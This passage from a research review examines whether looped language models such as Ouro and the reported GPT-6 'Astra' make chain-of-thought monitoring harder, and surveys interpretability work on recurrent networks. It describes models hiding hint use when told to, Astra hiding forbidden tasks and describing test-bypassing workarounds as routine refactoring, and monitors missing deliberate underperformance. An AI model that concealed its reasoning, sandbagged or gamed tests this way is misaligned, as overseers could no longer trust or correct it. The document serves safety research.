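Suppose the model tries a question four times without the hint and gets it right once. With the hint, it gets it right all four times. Three of the four correct answers are due to the hint, a share of 0.75. If the monitor flags only one of the four, the score is 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 0.33. If it flags three, the score is 1, the maximum. Wang and colleagues ran each question four times, so in this example one verdict from the monitor can change the question's score by 0.33.

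### Results with four and eight loops

The table shows the average scores, in per cent, when the researchers told the model not to mention the hint. In the last three tasks, the hint was a condition.

| Task | 1.4B, 4 loops | 1.4B, 8 loops | 2.6B, 4 loops | 2.6B, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 41.8 | 73.6 | 57.9 |
| Science | 40.8 | 23.6 | 52.2 | 43.8 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 43.6 | 47.1 | 43.1 |
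| Health | 39.4 | 59.3 | 39.3 | 32.9 |
| Safety | 10.0 | 9.0 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Law | 93.2 | 94.6 | 92.8 | 90.3 |
| Knowledge | 92.2 | 89.1 | 93.9 | 92.0 |
| Preference | 99.1 | 99.1 | 95.8 | 97.2 |
| Average | 63.4 | 57.5 | 64.3 | 59.6 |

Both models' scores fell on Logic, Science and Engineering, and the smaller model's fell further. Scores on the other five tasks did not fall consistently. On Health, the smaller model's score rose by 20 points, more than it fell on Science. The warning about a monitor lowered scores on the same three tasks.

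When the researchers did not tell the models to hide anything, doubling the loops lowered the average by only 2.3 points for the smaller model and 0.3 for the larger, but in science the fall was about 16 points for both. For the most part, extra loops made the text less revealing only when the researchers had given the model a reason to leave out the hint.

With eight loops, the smaller model solved 13% of the Logic puzzles without the hint and 49% with it, even when instructed to hide it. Most of its correct answers therefore still depended on the hint, but the chain of thought showed this less often. These results don't support the harmless explanation that more loops let the model solve the puzzles without the hint.

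Wang and colleagues give the example of a puzzle about which student wrote which chapter of a philosophy book. With four loops, the model referred to the user's guess 22 times in its chain of thought and treated it as the target. With six loops, it referred to the guess six times, mostly to check its own work. With eight, it gave the same assignment of students to chapters without mentioning the guess.

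They also ruled out two simpler explanations, that the extra loops had broken the models or had shortened their chains of thought. The models were about as accurate with eight loops as with four. When told to hide the hint, the larger model wrote an average of 3,489 tokens with four loops and 3,459 with eight, and the smaller one wrote slightly more with eight. Across 32 combinations of task, model and instruction, changes in the score did not correlate significantly with changes in accuracy or length.

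More loops also affected what the models told the user. On the Preference task, the smaller model's chain of thought almost always mentioned the condition. But when the monitor could see only the final answer, its score fell from 46% with four loops to 3% with eight, although nobody had told the model to hide anything. A user who saw only the answer would have lost nearly all sign of what had influenced it, and an overseer reading the chain of thought would not have noticed the change.

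### What the Ouro experiment can't settle

Eight loops is twice Ouro's default, and a model run outside its usual conditions may produce worse explanations for reasons unrelated to hidden reasoning. The larger model's results suggest this, since its scores on Logic, Science and Engineering were all higher with six loops than with four, and fell only with eight. If every added loop moved some reasoning out of the text, six loops should already have lowered the scores. The smaller model's scores did fall from four loops to six and again from six to eight, so the evidence from the two models conflicts.

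Chance may also have played a part. The Logic task has only 50 questions, and Wang and colleagues kept only those where the hint helped at every number of loops. Scores can also move far against the critics' prediction, as the large rise on Health shows.

The experiment could also understate the effect, because changing the number of loops when a model runs doesn't let it learn new behavior. If a developer trained a model with eight loops from the start and then rewarded it only for correct answers, the model might learn to leave out steps it no longer has to write down. Nick Kuhn and colleagues studied looped models through further training, and reported in September 2026 that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting.

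The results come from one family of models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues don't know whether the pattern holds for larger models or other looped designs, and they haven't established what causes the decline.

### Looped models against ordinary ones

Comparing models with and without loops can show whether loops make a large difference in practice, although the models also differ in many other ways. Wang and colleagues compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models. Two were similar in size, two had about 22 layers, and two had about 44 layers, to match Nanbeige's two passes.

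Nanbeige's reasoning was among the easiest to monitor. When it wasn't told to hide the hint, its average score was 81%, while the ordinary models scored between 66% and 77%. When it was told to, it scored 79%, higher than five of the six ordinary models. If two loops alone made written reasoning much less revealing, Nanbeige should have scored lower.

The ordinary models' averages under the same instruction ranged from 66% to 79%. This 13-point spread is more than twice the average decline from doubling Ouro's loops, so differences in training and design among ordinary models can matter more than the loops did in Ouro. But Nanbeige has only two loops, and its training may have offset a harmful effect of looping. The comparison is good evidence that looping does not always cause a large decline, but it provides little evidence about designs with many loops or latent feedback.

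### What is known about Astra's design

In the first days of September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved Astra's performance would also make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, also called looping. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of loops to keep the reasoning legible. This comes close to confirming that Astra has loops, but on 5 December *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

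The only available figure for Astra's depth is Pachocki's statement that it is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture when it released that model, so the statement doesn't translate into a number of layers. It also doesn't limit the number of loops, because a model with a quarter of GPT-4's layers could run all of them eight times and still be only twice as deep.

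The comparison with GPT-4 also leaves out Astra's predecessor, Sol, against which OpenAI measured Astra's decline. If GPT-4 had a depth of 100, Sol 50 and Astra 200, Pachocki's statement would be true, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol.

| Kind of evidence | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Press report | Part of Astra's architecture uses loops |
| Statements by OpenAI staff | The use of loops is limited, and the depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's |
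| Measurements | Astra's written reasoning reveals less than Sol's, and Astra can do more without writing |
| Unknown outside OpenAI | The number of loops, Sol's depth, whether looped states carry over between tokens, and how a version without loops would perform |

### How much less Astra's reasoning reveals

OpenAI tested Astra's monitorability by giving it tasks and asking a second model, Sol, questions about what Astra had done. In some tests, as in those with Ouro, Sol had to judge whether a hint had influenced the answer. In others, it had to identify the steps Astra had taken to solve a problem, or judge whether Astra had cheated on a coding task. The score is the share of real cases Sol catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears, so catching 80% and clearing 90% gives 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it clears no innocent ones.

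OpenAI did not encourage Astra to hide anything in these tests, but Astra's chain of thought was still less informative than Sol's at most lengths. The gap was widest when both models ran at medium effort, a setting at which Astra writes much less than Sol and more of its chains of thought are empty or nearly empty. OpenAI attributes most of the overall gap to Astra's shorter chains of thought. It had already reported in December 2025 that longer chains of thought are easier to monitor.

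When OpenAI compared texts of equal length, the gap between Astra and Sol narrowed for longer texts and largely closed in several tests. This comparison shows whether Astra reveals less than Sol in the same amount of text. The gap is larger when the models are compared at equal effort, which reflects what an overseer would get to read.

In two tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. One involved destructive actions, and the other medical questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of it. This resembles Ouro's behaviour with more loops, so the Ouro experiment is most relevant to this part of Astra's decline. The resemblance doesn't prove that loops were responsible, since earlier research had found ordinary models whose written reasoning left out the real reasons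 for their answers.

Some of the difference was also in wording. In coding tests that couldn't be passed honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly described it as a way around the restriction. OpenAI doesn't consider Astra's wording necessarily deliberate concealment.

Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's answers disclosed more. On the medical questions, for example, its final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often. But the monitors also did better because Astra's attempts to hide forbidden behaviour were clumsier. A monitor that also saw the chain of thought generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

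Astra was much better than Sol at keeping a forbidden task out of its chain of thought when OpenAI instructed it to hide the task. Monitors that could also see Astra's actions caught most attempts at sabotage but often missed deliberate underperformance. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal long reasoning inside unrelated text. A monitor could still detect a hidden task if the task required written working.

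### What Astra can do without writing

The most dramatic figure in the system card is the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) estimate that the competition problems Astra can solve without written reasoning take people almost nine times as long as the ones Sol can. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, in which case the estimate would measure memory as well as hidden reasoning. AISI also had little time for its tests.

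Other evidence suggests that contamination doesn't explain the whole increase. OpenAI found that Astra could do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could, including on tasks that require an immediate numerical answer and so leave no room for working elsewhere. In MBaert's test, Astra did about four times as many simple calculations as Sol without writing, and long lists of calculations are harder to memorise than published competition problems. Wang and colleagues also cite two outside researchers, Rohan Subramani and Neel Nanda, who found strong performance without a chain of thought.

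Loops add steps that never become text, so the clearest way they could reduce written reasoning is by helping a model finish tasks in its hidden states. A model that can do this needs to write less, whether the ability comes from loops, more layers or better training. The same ability could also explain some of the missing text in OpenAI's monitoring tests.

### How well Astra can shape its own text

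OpenAI measures chain-of-thought controllability by adding an instruction about the reasoning to an ordinary test question. The instruction might forbid certain keywords or require lowercase letters throughout. The full set contains more than 13,000 such tasks. Long texts are harder to control than short ones, so OpenAI compares chains of similar length. For those between 750 and 1,250 tokens, these were the shares that followed the instruction:

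- **GPT-5.5 Thinking:** 1.7%
- **GPT-5.6 Sol:** 16.1%
- **GPT-6 Astra:** 60.9%

In AISI's own version of the test, Astra complied in 93% of cases and Sol in 48%. Control again weakened over longer stretches of reasoning. AISI found Astra's unedited reasoning more compressed than Sol's and more often unclear, though generally still understandable.

One of OpenAI's examples suggests how a model's control over its chain of thought relates to its ability to reason without text. Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about something else. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then answered correctly. Because it didn't need the chain of thought to find the answer, it could write anything there. OpenAI reports that the two abilities improved together, as one would expect if hidden reasoning frees the text for other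 uses.

OpenAI is nevertheless "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the increase in controllability. It observed that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, which supports this view. A model's architecture normally stays the same during that stage, so the increase must have come from what the model learned. Loops might still have made the skill easier to learn. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without loops in the same way.

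This statement covers only controllability. In the system card's section on monitoring, OpenAI doesn't rule out that loops contributed to the increase in what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Korbak went further and attributed the whole decline in monitorability to intelligence rather than architecture.

### OpenAI's November study

OpenAI published further work on this question on 10 November. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) and 14 co-authors measured how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models affect no-CoT capability (what a model can do without written reasoning) and chain-of-thought controllability. Both are indirect measures of monitorability, and the researchers call them imperfect.

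The study found that "some architectural changes" improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Models also get better at this as they get better at predicting text in pretraining. Reinforcement learning and model-written training data can instead make a model better at controlling its chain of thought. The study predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

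This partly supports the critics, because OpenAI now accepts that architecture can increase hidden reasoning. It doesn't contradict the system card, which rules out architecture as a cause only for controllability. Korbak's broader claim can still be true if Astra's changes had little effect, but it is harder to defend as a general rule.

The effects of architecture and pretraining are hard to separate in the November findings. Developers measure pretraining by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. draganover collects evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at solving problems without written reasoning, and argues that architectural improvements can add to this effect.

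Loops can lower perplexity for the same training budget, as in the experiments Raschka described. Attributing all improvements in perplexity to pretraining would therefore understate the effect of loops.

AISI also found a decline when it tested leading models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) summarises those tests and reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". A decline across several companies' models would fit OpenAI's view that capability is the common cause, but only if those models don't also have loops. This is hard to check because few companies publish their designs.

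### How much of Astra's decline loops could explain

Loops probably explain little of the increase in controllability. Controllability grew during reinforcement learning, and the November study found that this kind of training can increase it.

Astra's loops are a more plausible cause of its ability to work without writing out its reasoning, but probably not the main one. Its sevenfold lead over GPT-4 in MBaert's test is much larger than one would expect from doubling the depth, although this argument fails if the loops pass hidden states from one token to the next.

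The decline in ordinary monitoring tests is the hardest to attribute to particular causes. Most of it came from shorter chains of thought, and doubling Ouro's loops didn't shorten its text. Ouro's average score also changed little unless the researchers told it to hide something, whereas Astra revealed less without any such instruction. Both differences are evidence against loops as the direct cause. But Astra presumably went through reinforcement learning with its loops in place, unlike Ouro with eight loops, so it could have learned to write less because it could do more in each pass.

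On this evidence, loops are more likely to explain a minor part of Astra's decline than most of it. Of the missing figures, Sol's depth could most easily change this judgement. If Sol is about as deep as GPT-4, Astra's loops added at most a factor of two, and other causes must explain most of the decline. If Sol is much shallower, hidden computation may have grown far more from Sol to Astra than Pachocki's comparison suggests.

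## Whether circuits with loops can be reverse-engineered

If a model's written reasoning reveals less about what it is doing, overseers have to rely more on its weights and hidden states. Critics of feedback expect loops to make these harder to analyse. Researchers have now traced circuits in several small networks with loops, which provides some evidence. A circuit, in this sense, is the set of parts that carries out a particular task, together with the connections between them. (It has little to do with the circuits of simple gates that researchers use to calculate opaque serial depth.)

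### Circuit analysis without loops

Suppose researchers want to know how a transformer completes the sentence "The capital of France is". A typical analysis goes like this:

1. They write a second prompt with Italy in place of France, and measure how strongly the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome" after each prompt.
2. They draw the network as a graph. Its parts are the small feedforward networks and the attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each attention step. An arrow leads from each part to every later part that can use its output.
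3. They run the France prompt again, but replace one part's output with its output from the Italy prompt. If the answer shifts towards "Rome", that part carries information about the country.
4. They patch single arrows to find out which later parts use this information, usually working backwards from the answer.
5. They remove the parts that seem not to matter, by replacing each one's output with its average over many prompts, and check that the rest of the network still gives the same answers.
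6. They examine the weights and activity of the remaining parts to work out what each one does.

Working backwards in step 4 relies on the graph being acyclic: no path along the arrows returns to its starting point, so every trace ends at the input. In a network with a loop, a trace can return to the part where it began. The researchers also have to decide in steps 3 and 5 whether to replace a part's output in one round or in all of them.

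Unrolling the loop removes the cycles, so all six steps can go ahead, but the results need more careful interpretation.

### One unit unrolled for three steps

The smallest possible example is a single unit that receives a constant input of 8 and half of its own previous state:

> hₜ = 8 + 0.5·hₜ₋₁

Starting from h₀ = 0, its states are 8, 12 and 14, and the last is the output. If a researcher replaces the first state with 0, the second falls from 12 to 8 and the third from 14 to 12. The patch changes every later state, by an amount that halves at each step.

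The same patch has a larger effect at a later step. Setting the second state to 0 lowers the output by 6, and setting the third to 0 lowers it by 14. The unit's importance therefore depends on the step, and a researcher who patched only the first step could wrongly conclude that the unit hardly matters.

Removing the feedback weight has a similar complication. Removing it only at the second step lowers the output by 2, and removing it only at the third step lowers the output by 6. Removing it at both steps also lowers the output by 6, rather than the sum, 8, because the cut at the third step already blocks everything the second step would have passed on. Two successive layers of an ordinary network can interact in the same way, but each layer has its own weight, which the researcher can delete separately.

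The input reaches the output along three routes, contributing 8 directly, 4 after one trip round the loop and 2 after two. With one unit, each further step adds one route, but in larger networks the number of routes grows exponentially. Information in a transformer can pass through or skip each layer, so four layers give 2⁴ = 16 routes. Running the same four layers eight times gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, as many as an ordinary network with 32 layers.

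### Fixed points

Networks with loops also allow a shortcut for analysis that ordinary networks do not. If the unit above keeps running, its state approaches its fixed point, 16, and the remaining distance halves at every step. The numbers 16 and 0.5 therefore describe every step, however long the unit runs.

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, turned this idea into a method for trained recurrent networks. Such networks are nonlinear, so no single formula like "halve the distance" holds everywhere. Close to a fixed point, however, a simple linear rule is a good approximation. Finding that rule is called linearisation. Take a unit with the update

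> x ← 1.25x − 0.25x³

It has fixed points at −1, 0 and 1. The slope of the formula at each point determines whether nearby states move toward it or away from it. At 1 and −1 the slope is 0.5, so small deviations roughly halve at each step. A state of 0.98, for example, moves to about 0.99. At 0 the slope is 1.25, so small deviations grow by about a quarter at each step, and the state moves away until it settles at 1 or −1.

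This unit can store one bit. If it rests at 1 and an input pulse pushes it down to 0.2, it returns to 1. If a stronger pulse pushes it to −0.2, it goes to −1 and stays there. An analyst can explain this behaviour from the three fixed points and their slopes, without following every possible sequence of states.

In a network with many units, a table of slopes (the Jacobian matrix) takes the place of the single slope. It shows in which directions the state returns to the fixed point and in which it moves away. A point that attracts in some directions and repels in others is a saddle, like a mountain pass between two valleys. To find such points, Sussillo and Barak minimise

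> q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

where F(x) is the speed and direction in which the state x is changing. At a fixed point, q is zero. The search starts many times, from states that the network passes through in normal operation. It also finds slow points, where the state barely moves and linearisation can still work.

Sussillo and Barak tested the method on a network of 1,000 units trained to store three bits. Pulses on three inputs set each bit to +1 or −1, which gives eight possible memories. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction, and these controlled the switch from one memory to another. As Sussillo and Barak gradually strengthened an input pulse, the network's state came closer to a saddle and finally crossed over to the new memory. Two more fixed points had four unstable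 directions and no obvious use. A complete list of the network's fixed points can therefore include some that don't help explain the task.

The method has theoretical support. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) cites a theorem guaranteeing that a nonlinear system near a fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation, provided the point is "hyperbolic", meaning that small deviations from it grow or shrink in every direction. The theorem doesn't cover an ideal line attractor, a line of points where the state can rest, because deviations along the line do neither. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) applied the method to networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative, and found line attractor dynamics, which let a network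 keep a running score. The linear approximation may still be informative in such cases, even without the theorem's guarantee.

Fixed points also depend on the input. The search for fixed points in the sentiment networks held the input at zero, so it shows how a network retains information from earlier words but reveals less about how it responds to the next one. The method suits looped transformers better, because the text stays the same while the loop runs on a token.

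### Looped language models

Some interpretability tools for transformers work on recurrent language models with little change. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) tested them on Mamba and RWKV, which carry a compressed state from token to token. The tools included a trained version of the logit lens and steering vectors, which researchers add to hidden states to push a model towards a behaviour, such as answering factually. The researchers also introduced a way to steer the compressed state itself. But Mamba and RWKV use only a simple mathematical form of recurrence, so that they can train in parallel, and they lack the path from top layers to bottom layers that worries critics. In 2026, researchers took up the same question for looped transformers, which feed late states back into early layers.

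Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, looked for fixed points in four looped language models. They ran each model for 128 rounds on 256 school maths problems and measured how far the state at each layer was from its final value. Three models settled quickly: the research model by Geiping and colleagues, a version of Meta's Llama converted to use loops, and the 770-million-parameter Parcae. The smaller Ouro model kept drifting.

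In the three stable models, each layer generally had its own fixed point. The hidden state in a stable looped model repeats the same cycle in every round. For example, if a loop has one layer that adds 6 and a second that halves the result, a state of 6 becomes 12 after the first layer and 6 again after the second, and every later round repeats these values.

Blayney and colleagues also tested untrained models to see what makes a loop stable. Most designs settled when they received a fresh copy of the input in every round, and none settled without it. Ouro's way of rescaling its states prevented settling even with the fresh copy. In three models that other researchers had converted to loops, the linear part of each round roughly halves deviations, much as in the one-unit example.

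Blayney and colleagues also found that, in most of the looped models, each round went through a sequence of stages similar to that of an ordinary language model. In ordinary models, some layers mainly mix information across the text, middle layers tend to hold the representations most useful for other tasks, and late layers refine the prediction of the next token. Ouro's mixing pattern resembled that of ordinary Llama models, although Ouro was trained with loops from the start. Parcae's resembled that of a control model with the same number of parameters, trained with a single round. The model by Geiping and colleagues resembled no known feedforward model, which Blayney and colleagues attribute to its repeated rescaling of hidden states.

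If a layer does the same thing in every round, an analyst has to explain it only once. Existing knowledge about ordinary models may also carry over. But reuse can require layers to perform an extra function. Ouro has no separate output layers after its loop, so at the start of a later round its early layers have to turn a nearly finished prediction back into a form that the middle layers can use, which an ordinary model's early layers never have to do.

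These findings are also coarse, because they show which layers mix information but not how the model solves a maths problem. A fixed point describes only where a computation ends, and much of the reasoning may happen before the state settles.

### A planning algorithm in a Sokoban player

The most detailed account of a network with top-down feedback is of one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a single wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The network's design comes from *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). Its three layers run three times before each move, and the top layer's state goes back to the bottom layer. The hidden states also carry over from one move to the next. Training rewards good play but doesn't explicitly teach planning.

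Researchers first studied its plans with probes, simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a hidden state. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the next box would leave it. To test whether the network used this information, they built levels with a short and a long route and edited the hidden state to favour the long one. The edit worked in 56% to 81% of cases, depending on the layer, when the routes were for a box, and in at least 90% when they were for the player. Random edits of similar size worked in at most 34%.

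Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own 1.29-million-parameter version. Their probes predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They reported with low confidence that the network did not search, meaning that it did not compare several plans and choose the best.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights more closely and found that the plan was visible without probes. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the board. They inspected all 96 and labelled 75. In a "box moves right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means the player will push a box to the right from there.

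They then worked out from the weights how the network builds a plan:

- One set of weights starts short path segments at the boxes and at the targets.
- A second set extends these segments by a square or so at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It prefers straight lines and turns when the way ahead is blocked.
- Walls produce negative numbers. The same weights that extend a path also carry these back along it, which erases the dead end and lets another route take over.
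- Where two routes compete for the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

When the researchers cut the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active. The network can therefore hold alternative routes at the same time and select one, which the earlier probes had not shown.

Further experiments support the labels. Taufeeque and colleagues classed 59 channels as carrying the plan. When they erased the stored contents of these channels before each new calculation, the share of puzzles solved fell by 58%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 11%, and erasing a random 37 of the plan channels lowered it by 41%. Editing the channels that hold the next move changed the player's action as intended in about 99% of cases. The researchers also found the main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

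Understanding the weights also gave the researchers some control over the network. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but they got it to solve a 40-by-40 board by making the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong. They also found a mismatch between the reward and what the network had learned. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the plan channels don't represent route length. The network usually picks the shorter route because it connects to its target first, and the researchers could exploit this to make the network take the longer one. Overseers would want to find this kind of mismatch in a more capable system.

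The explanation is incomplete. Twenty-one channels have no label, and even for the labelled ones, a simple formula based on the labels reproduces the activity only moderately well, with a correlation of 66% for channels that track boxes and 48% for those that combine several directions. Taufeeque and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, because the formula ignores plans that the network evaluates and discards.

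### A search circuit in a latent reasoner

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, traced a circuit in a model closer to Coconut, which feeds its top hidden state back to the bottom in place of a token. Each puzzle is a shuffled list of statements of the form "A is B", and the model has to say which of two candidates can be reached by following the statements from a given starting point. The model was trained on puzzles with three to six links and then tested on puzzles with seven to twelve.

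Cheng and Zhang trained five versions of the same four-layer transformer. The one they analysed most closely produces six hidden states in succession, each from the one before, and then has to answer from these six states alone, without access to the puzzle. Its 20 parts are 16 attention heads and four small feedforward networks. They removed the parts one at a time, as in step 5 above, taking each out of all five transitions between the states at once. They calculated each part's average output separately for each transition, because its typical output may differ from one transition to the next.

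Eight parts were enough to match the full model's choice in 91.9% of cases, and in 90.9% on puzzles not used for the pruning. Eight randomly chosen parts matched it in 55.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance with two candidates.

One attention head in the top layer finds statements whose first term the search has already reached and retrieves the second term. The feedforward network in the same layer helps add the result to the next hidden state, so the set of reached terms grows from round to round. This attention head and two others also compare the set with the two candidates. The head's weights therefore serve at least two purposes, and a single label for it would be misleading.

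The order in which links affect the model's hidden states matches a search along the chain. Cheng and Zhang changed an intermediate link in a puzzle and transplanted hidden states from the changed puzzle into the original. If the changed link was near the start of the chain, transplanting states from early rounds onwards affected the answer. If it was further along, only states from later rounds did. But a round doesn't always correspond to one link, since the model can follow several in a single round.

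Part of this clarity comes from the restriction on the final answer. A version that could still use the puzzle while answering performed nearly as well, but its pattern was less clear. The pruning covered only the loop, not the components that read the puzzle and write the answer, so the eight parts do not fully explain the model.

### Looped and separate layers on the same task

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison. Its task uses 16 nodes arranged in a circle. The prompt lists the connections in random order and gives a starting node and a number of hops. The correct answer is the node reached after those hops. The correct node at each intermediate hop is also known, so researchers can check where in the network it appears.

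Both models apply 32 layers in total. One runs four layers eight times and has 3.2 million parameters, while the other has 32 separate layers and 25.7 million parameters. The table shows how many of five training runs learned the task at each learning rate, which sets the size of the weight adjustments.

| Learning rate | Four layers, eight rounds | 32 separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
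| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Both designs work at the middle rate, so they can be compared there. Sesodia and colleagues trained probes to read each intermediate node after every layer and examined three runs of each design on four-hop questions. In the looped model, the first node became readable after seven or eight layer applications, the others followed in order, and the answer appeared after 16 to 24. In the model with separate layers, almost nothing was readable before layer 25. The intermediate nodes and the answer then appeared within a few layers of each other.

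The looped model's gradual progress is easier for an analyst to follow, but the probes read only one position in the text, just before the answer. The model with separate layers may do useful work earlier at other positions, or in a form that a simple probe can't read. Training also affected the result. When Sesodia and colleagues also trained three of the intermediate layers to predict the answer, the model with separate layers solved the task in two of five runs at the highest learning rate, and in both runs its progress was gradual, much like the looped model's.

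To test whether the looped model uses its intermediate states, they replaced them with states from a second prompt that had the same circle but a different starting node. In three of five runs, at least 97% of the answers matched the second prompt when they swapped the states after the second round or later. In a fourth run, this happened only after the sixth round. In the fifth, which had learned the task less well, the swap never reliably had this effect.

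A harder test gave weaker results. If the copied state simply identified the current node, the model should be able to continue from that node on a different circle. It did so in only 19% of cases in the best run and hardly ever in the others, so the state can't be a simple pointer to the current node. In addition, one run of another looped model answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly although most of the intermediate nodes never became readable. Following one hop per round therefore describes many runs well, but not all of them.

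Intermediate steps may be harder to read in other looped models. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, studied a recurrent model with 30 million parameters and could not decode any intermediate step into vocabulary tokens. The answer appeared abruptly in a single round.

### How the looped networks compare with feedforward ones

The table compares what researchers have explained in each case with what they did for a network without loops.

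| Network with loops | Size | What researchers explained | Feedforward counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban player | 1.29 million parameters | 75 of 96 channels, and the main planning algorithm from the weights | A 24-block network; probes and edits only |
| Latent reasoner | 4 layers, 20 parts | 8 parts that reproduce 91.9% of choices | The same transformer answering directly; no circuit traced |
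| Looped transformer on the circle task | 3.2 million parameters | Order of the intermediate steps in most runs | 32 separate layers; probes only |
| Looped language models | Up to 3.5 billion parameters | Fixed points and broad stages, but no algorithm | Control for one model; broad stages only |

No study has reverse-engineered a looped network and a feedforward one in the same detail, matched for task, performance and depth, and compared how hard each was to explain. So the evidence can show that loops don't prevent a detailed explanation, but not that they make one easier.

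The Sokoban case shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of the loop. The network's hidden state has the same layout as the board, so a researcher can look at a channel and see a path. This layout comes from the type of layer and doesn't require feedback. Bush and colleagues applied their probes to a feedforward Sokoban player with the same kind of layout and found that it too seemed to build a plan step by step, first for the boxes and then for the player. Edits to its first layer were very successful. Bush and colleagues call these results preliminary, but Taufeeque and colleagues also reported in 2024 that a feedforward player represented its plan in a form that affected its moves. Researchers could therefore read both kinds of network with probes. Nobody has yet traced the feedforward player's algorithm through its weights, which could be harder because each of its 24 blocks has its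 own weights.

Networks with and without loops are also difficult to match on performance. In the experiments that introduced the Sokoban design, deep feedforward networks did not play as well as the best recurrent ones. In the study by Cheng and Zhang, the version that answered directly relied heavily on a shortcut, tending to choose the candidate that fewer statements pointed to. This shortcut is easy to describe but often fails on longer puzzles. A feedforward network can therefore look easier to understand simply because it has learned a cruder method.

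Research on ordinary language models covers much larger networks, but usually in less depth. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that those studies yield simpler algorithms, or explanations that hold only for a particular prompt, whereas their own analysis of the weights applies to every puzzle. They consider it the most detailed account of any network of comparable complexity. If they are right, feedback did not prevent reverse-engineering at that size. But the largest looped language model in the table has about 2,700 times as many parameters as their network, and nobody has traced an algorithm of this kind in it.

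The choice of tasks also made the analysis easier. In Sokoban, the "A is B" puzzles and the circle task, researchers knew in advance what a sensible intermediate step would look like, so they could check each hidden state against a correct answer. In open-ended writing or planning, they wouldn't know this and would first have to guess which concepts a model uses.

Latent feedback in a language model would be harder to reverse-engineer for further reasons. The looped transformers received the same text in every round, and the latent reasoner took only six steps. With latent feedback, the input changes with every token, so a fixed point found for one token may not exist for the next.

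## Whether reasoning in hidden states can be translated into words

Overseers may not need a complete account of a network's circuits if they can translate its hidden states into words. People and automated monitors could then check the translation for signs of trouble, as they now check a chain of thought. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested how well such translation works for Coconut and a related design, CODI. Both designs feed the top hidden state back in as the next input. CODI trains alongside a model that writes out its reasoning, and it learns to match that model's hidden state at one key token.

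Dilgren and Wiegreffe built both designs on GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about 1.2 billion). They trained a separate version for each of three datasets, one of school maths problems and two of logic puzzles. Every version produced six hidden states before it answered.

### Decoding an arithmetic problem

Vocabulary projection uses the model's output matrix, which contains a list of numbers for every token. To score a token, an analyst multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching number in the token's list and adds up the products. Suppose the state is (2, 1), the list for "30" is (1, 1) and the list for "40" is (−1, 2). Then "30" scores 2 + 1 = 3 and "40" scores −2 + 2 = 0, which makes "30" about 20 times as likely as "40". An analyst can do this for any hidden state, including those that Coconut never turns into words.

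In one of the maths problems, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the model has to work out how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus took her. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The GPT-2 version of Coconut answered correctly. The table shows some of the ten most likely tokens for each of its hidden states. The first six states were fed back into the model as inputs, and the model produced the seventh after processing the sixth.

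| State | Likeliest token | Others in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A separator mark | 3, 10, 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 20, 300 |
| 3 | An end-of-text marker | "whereas", "plus" |
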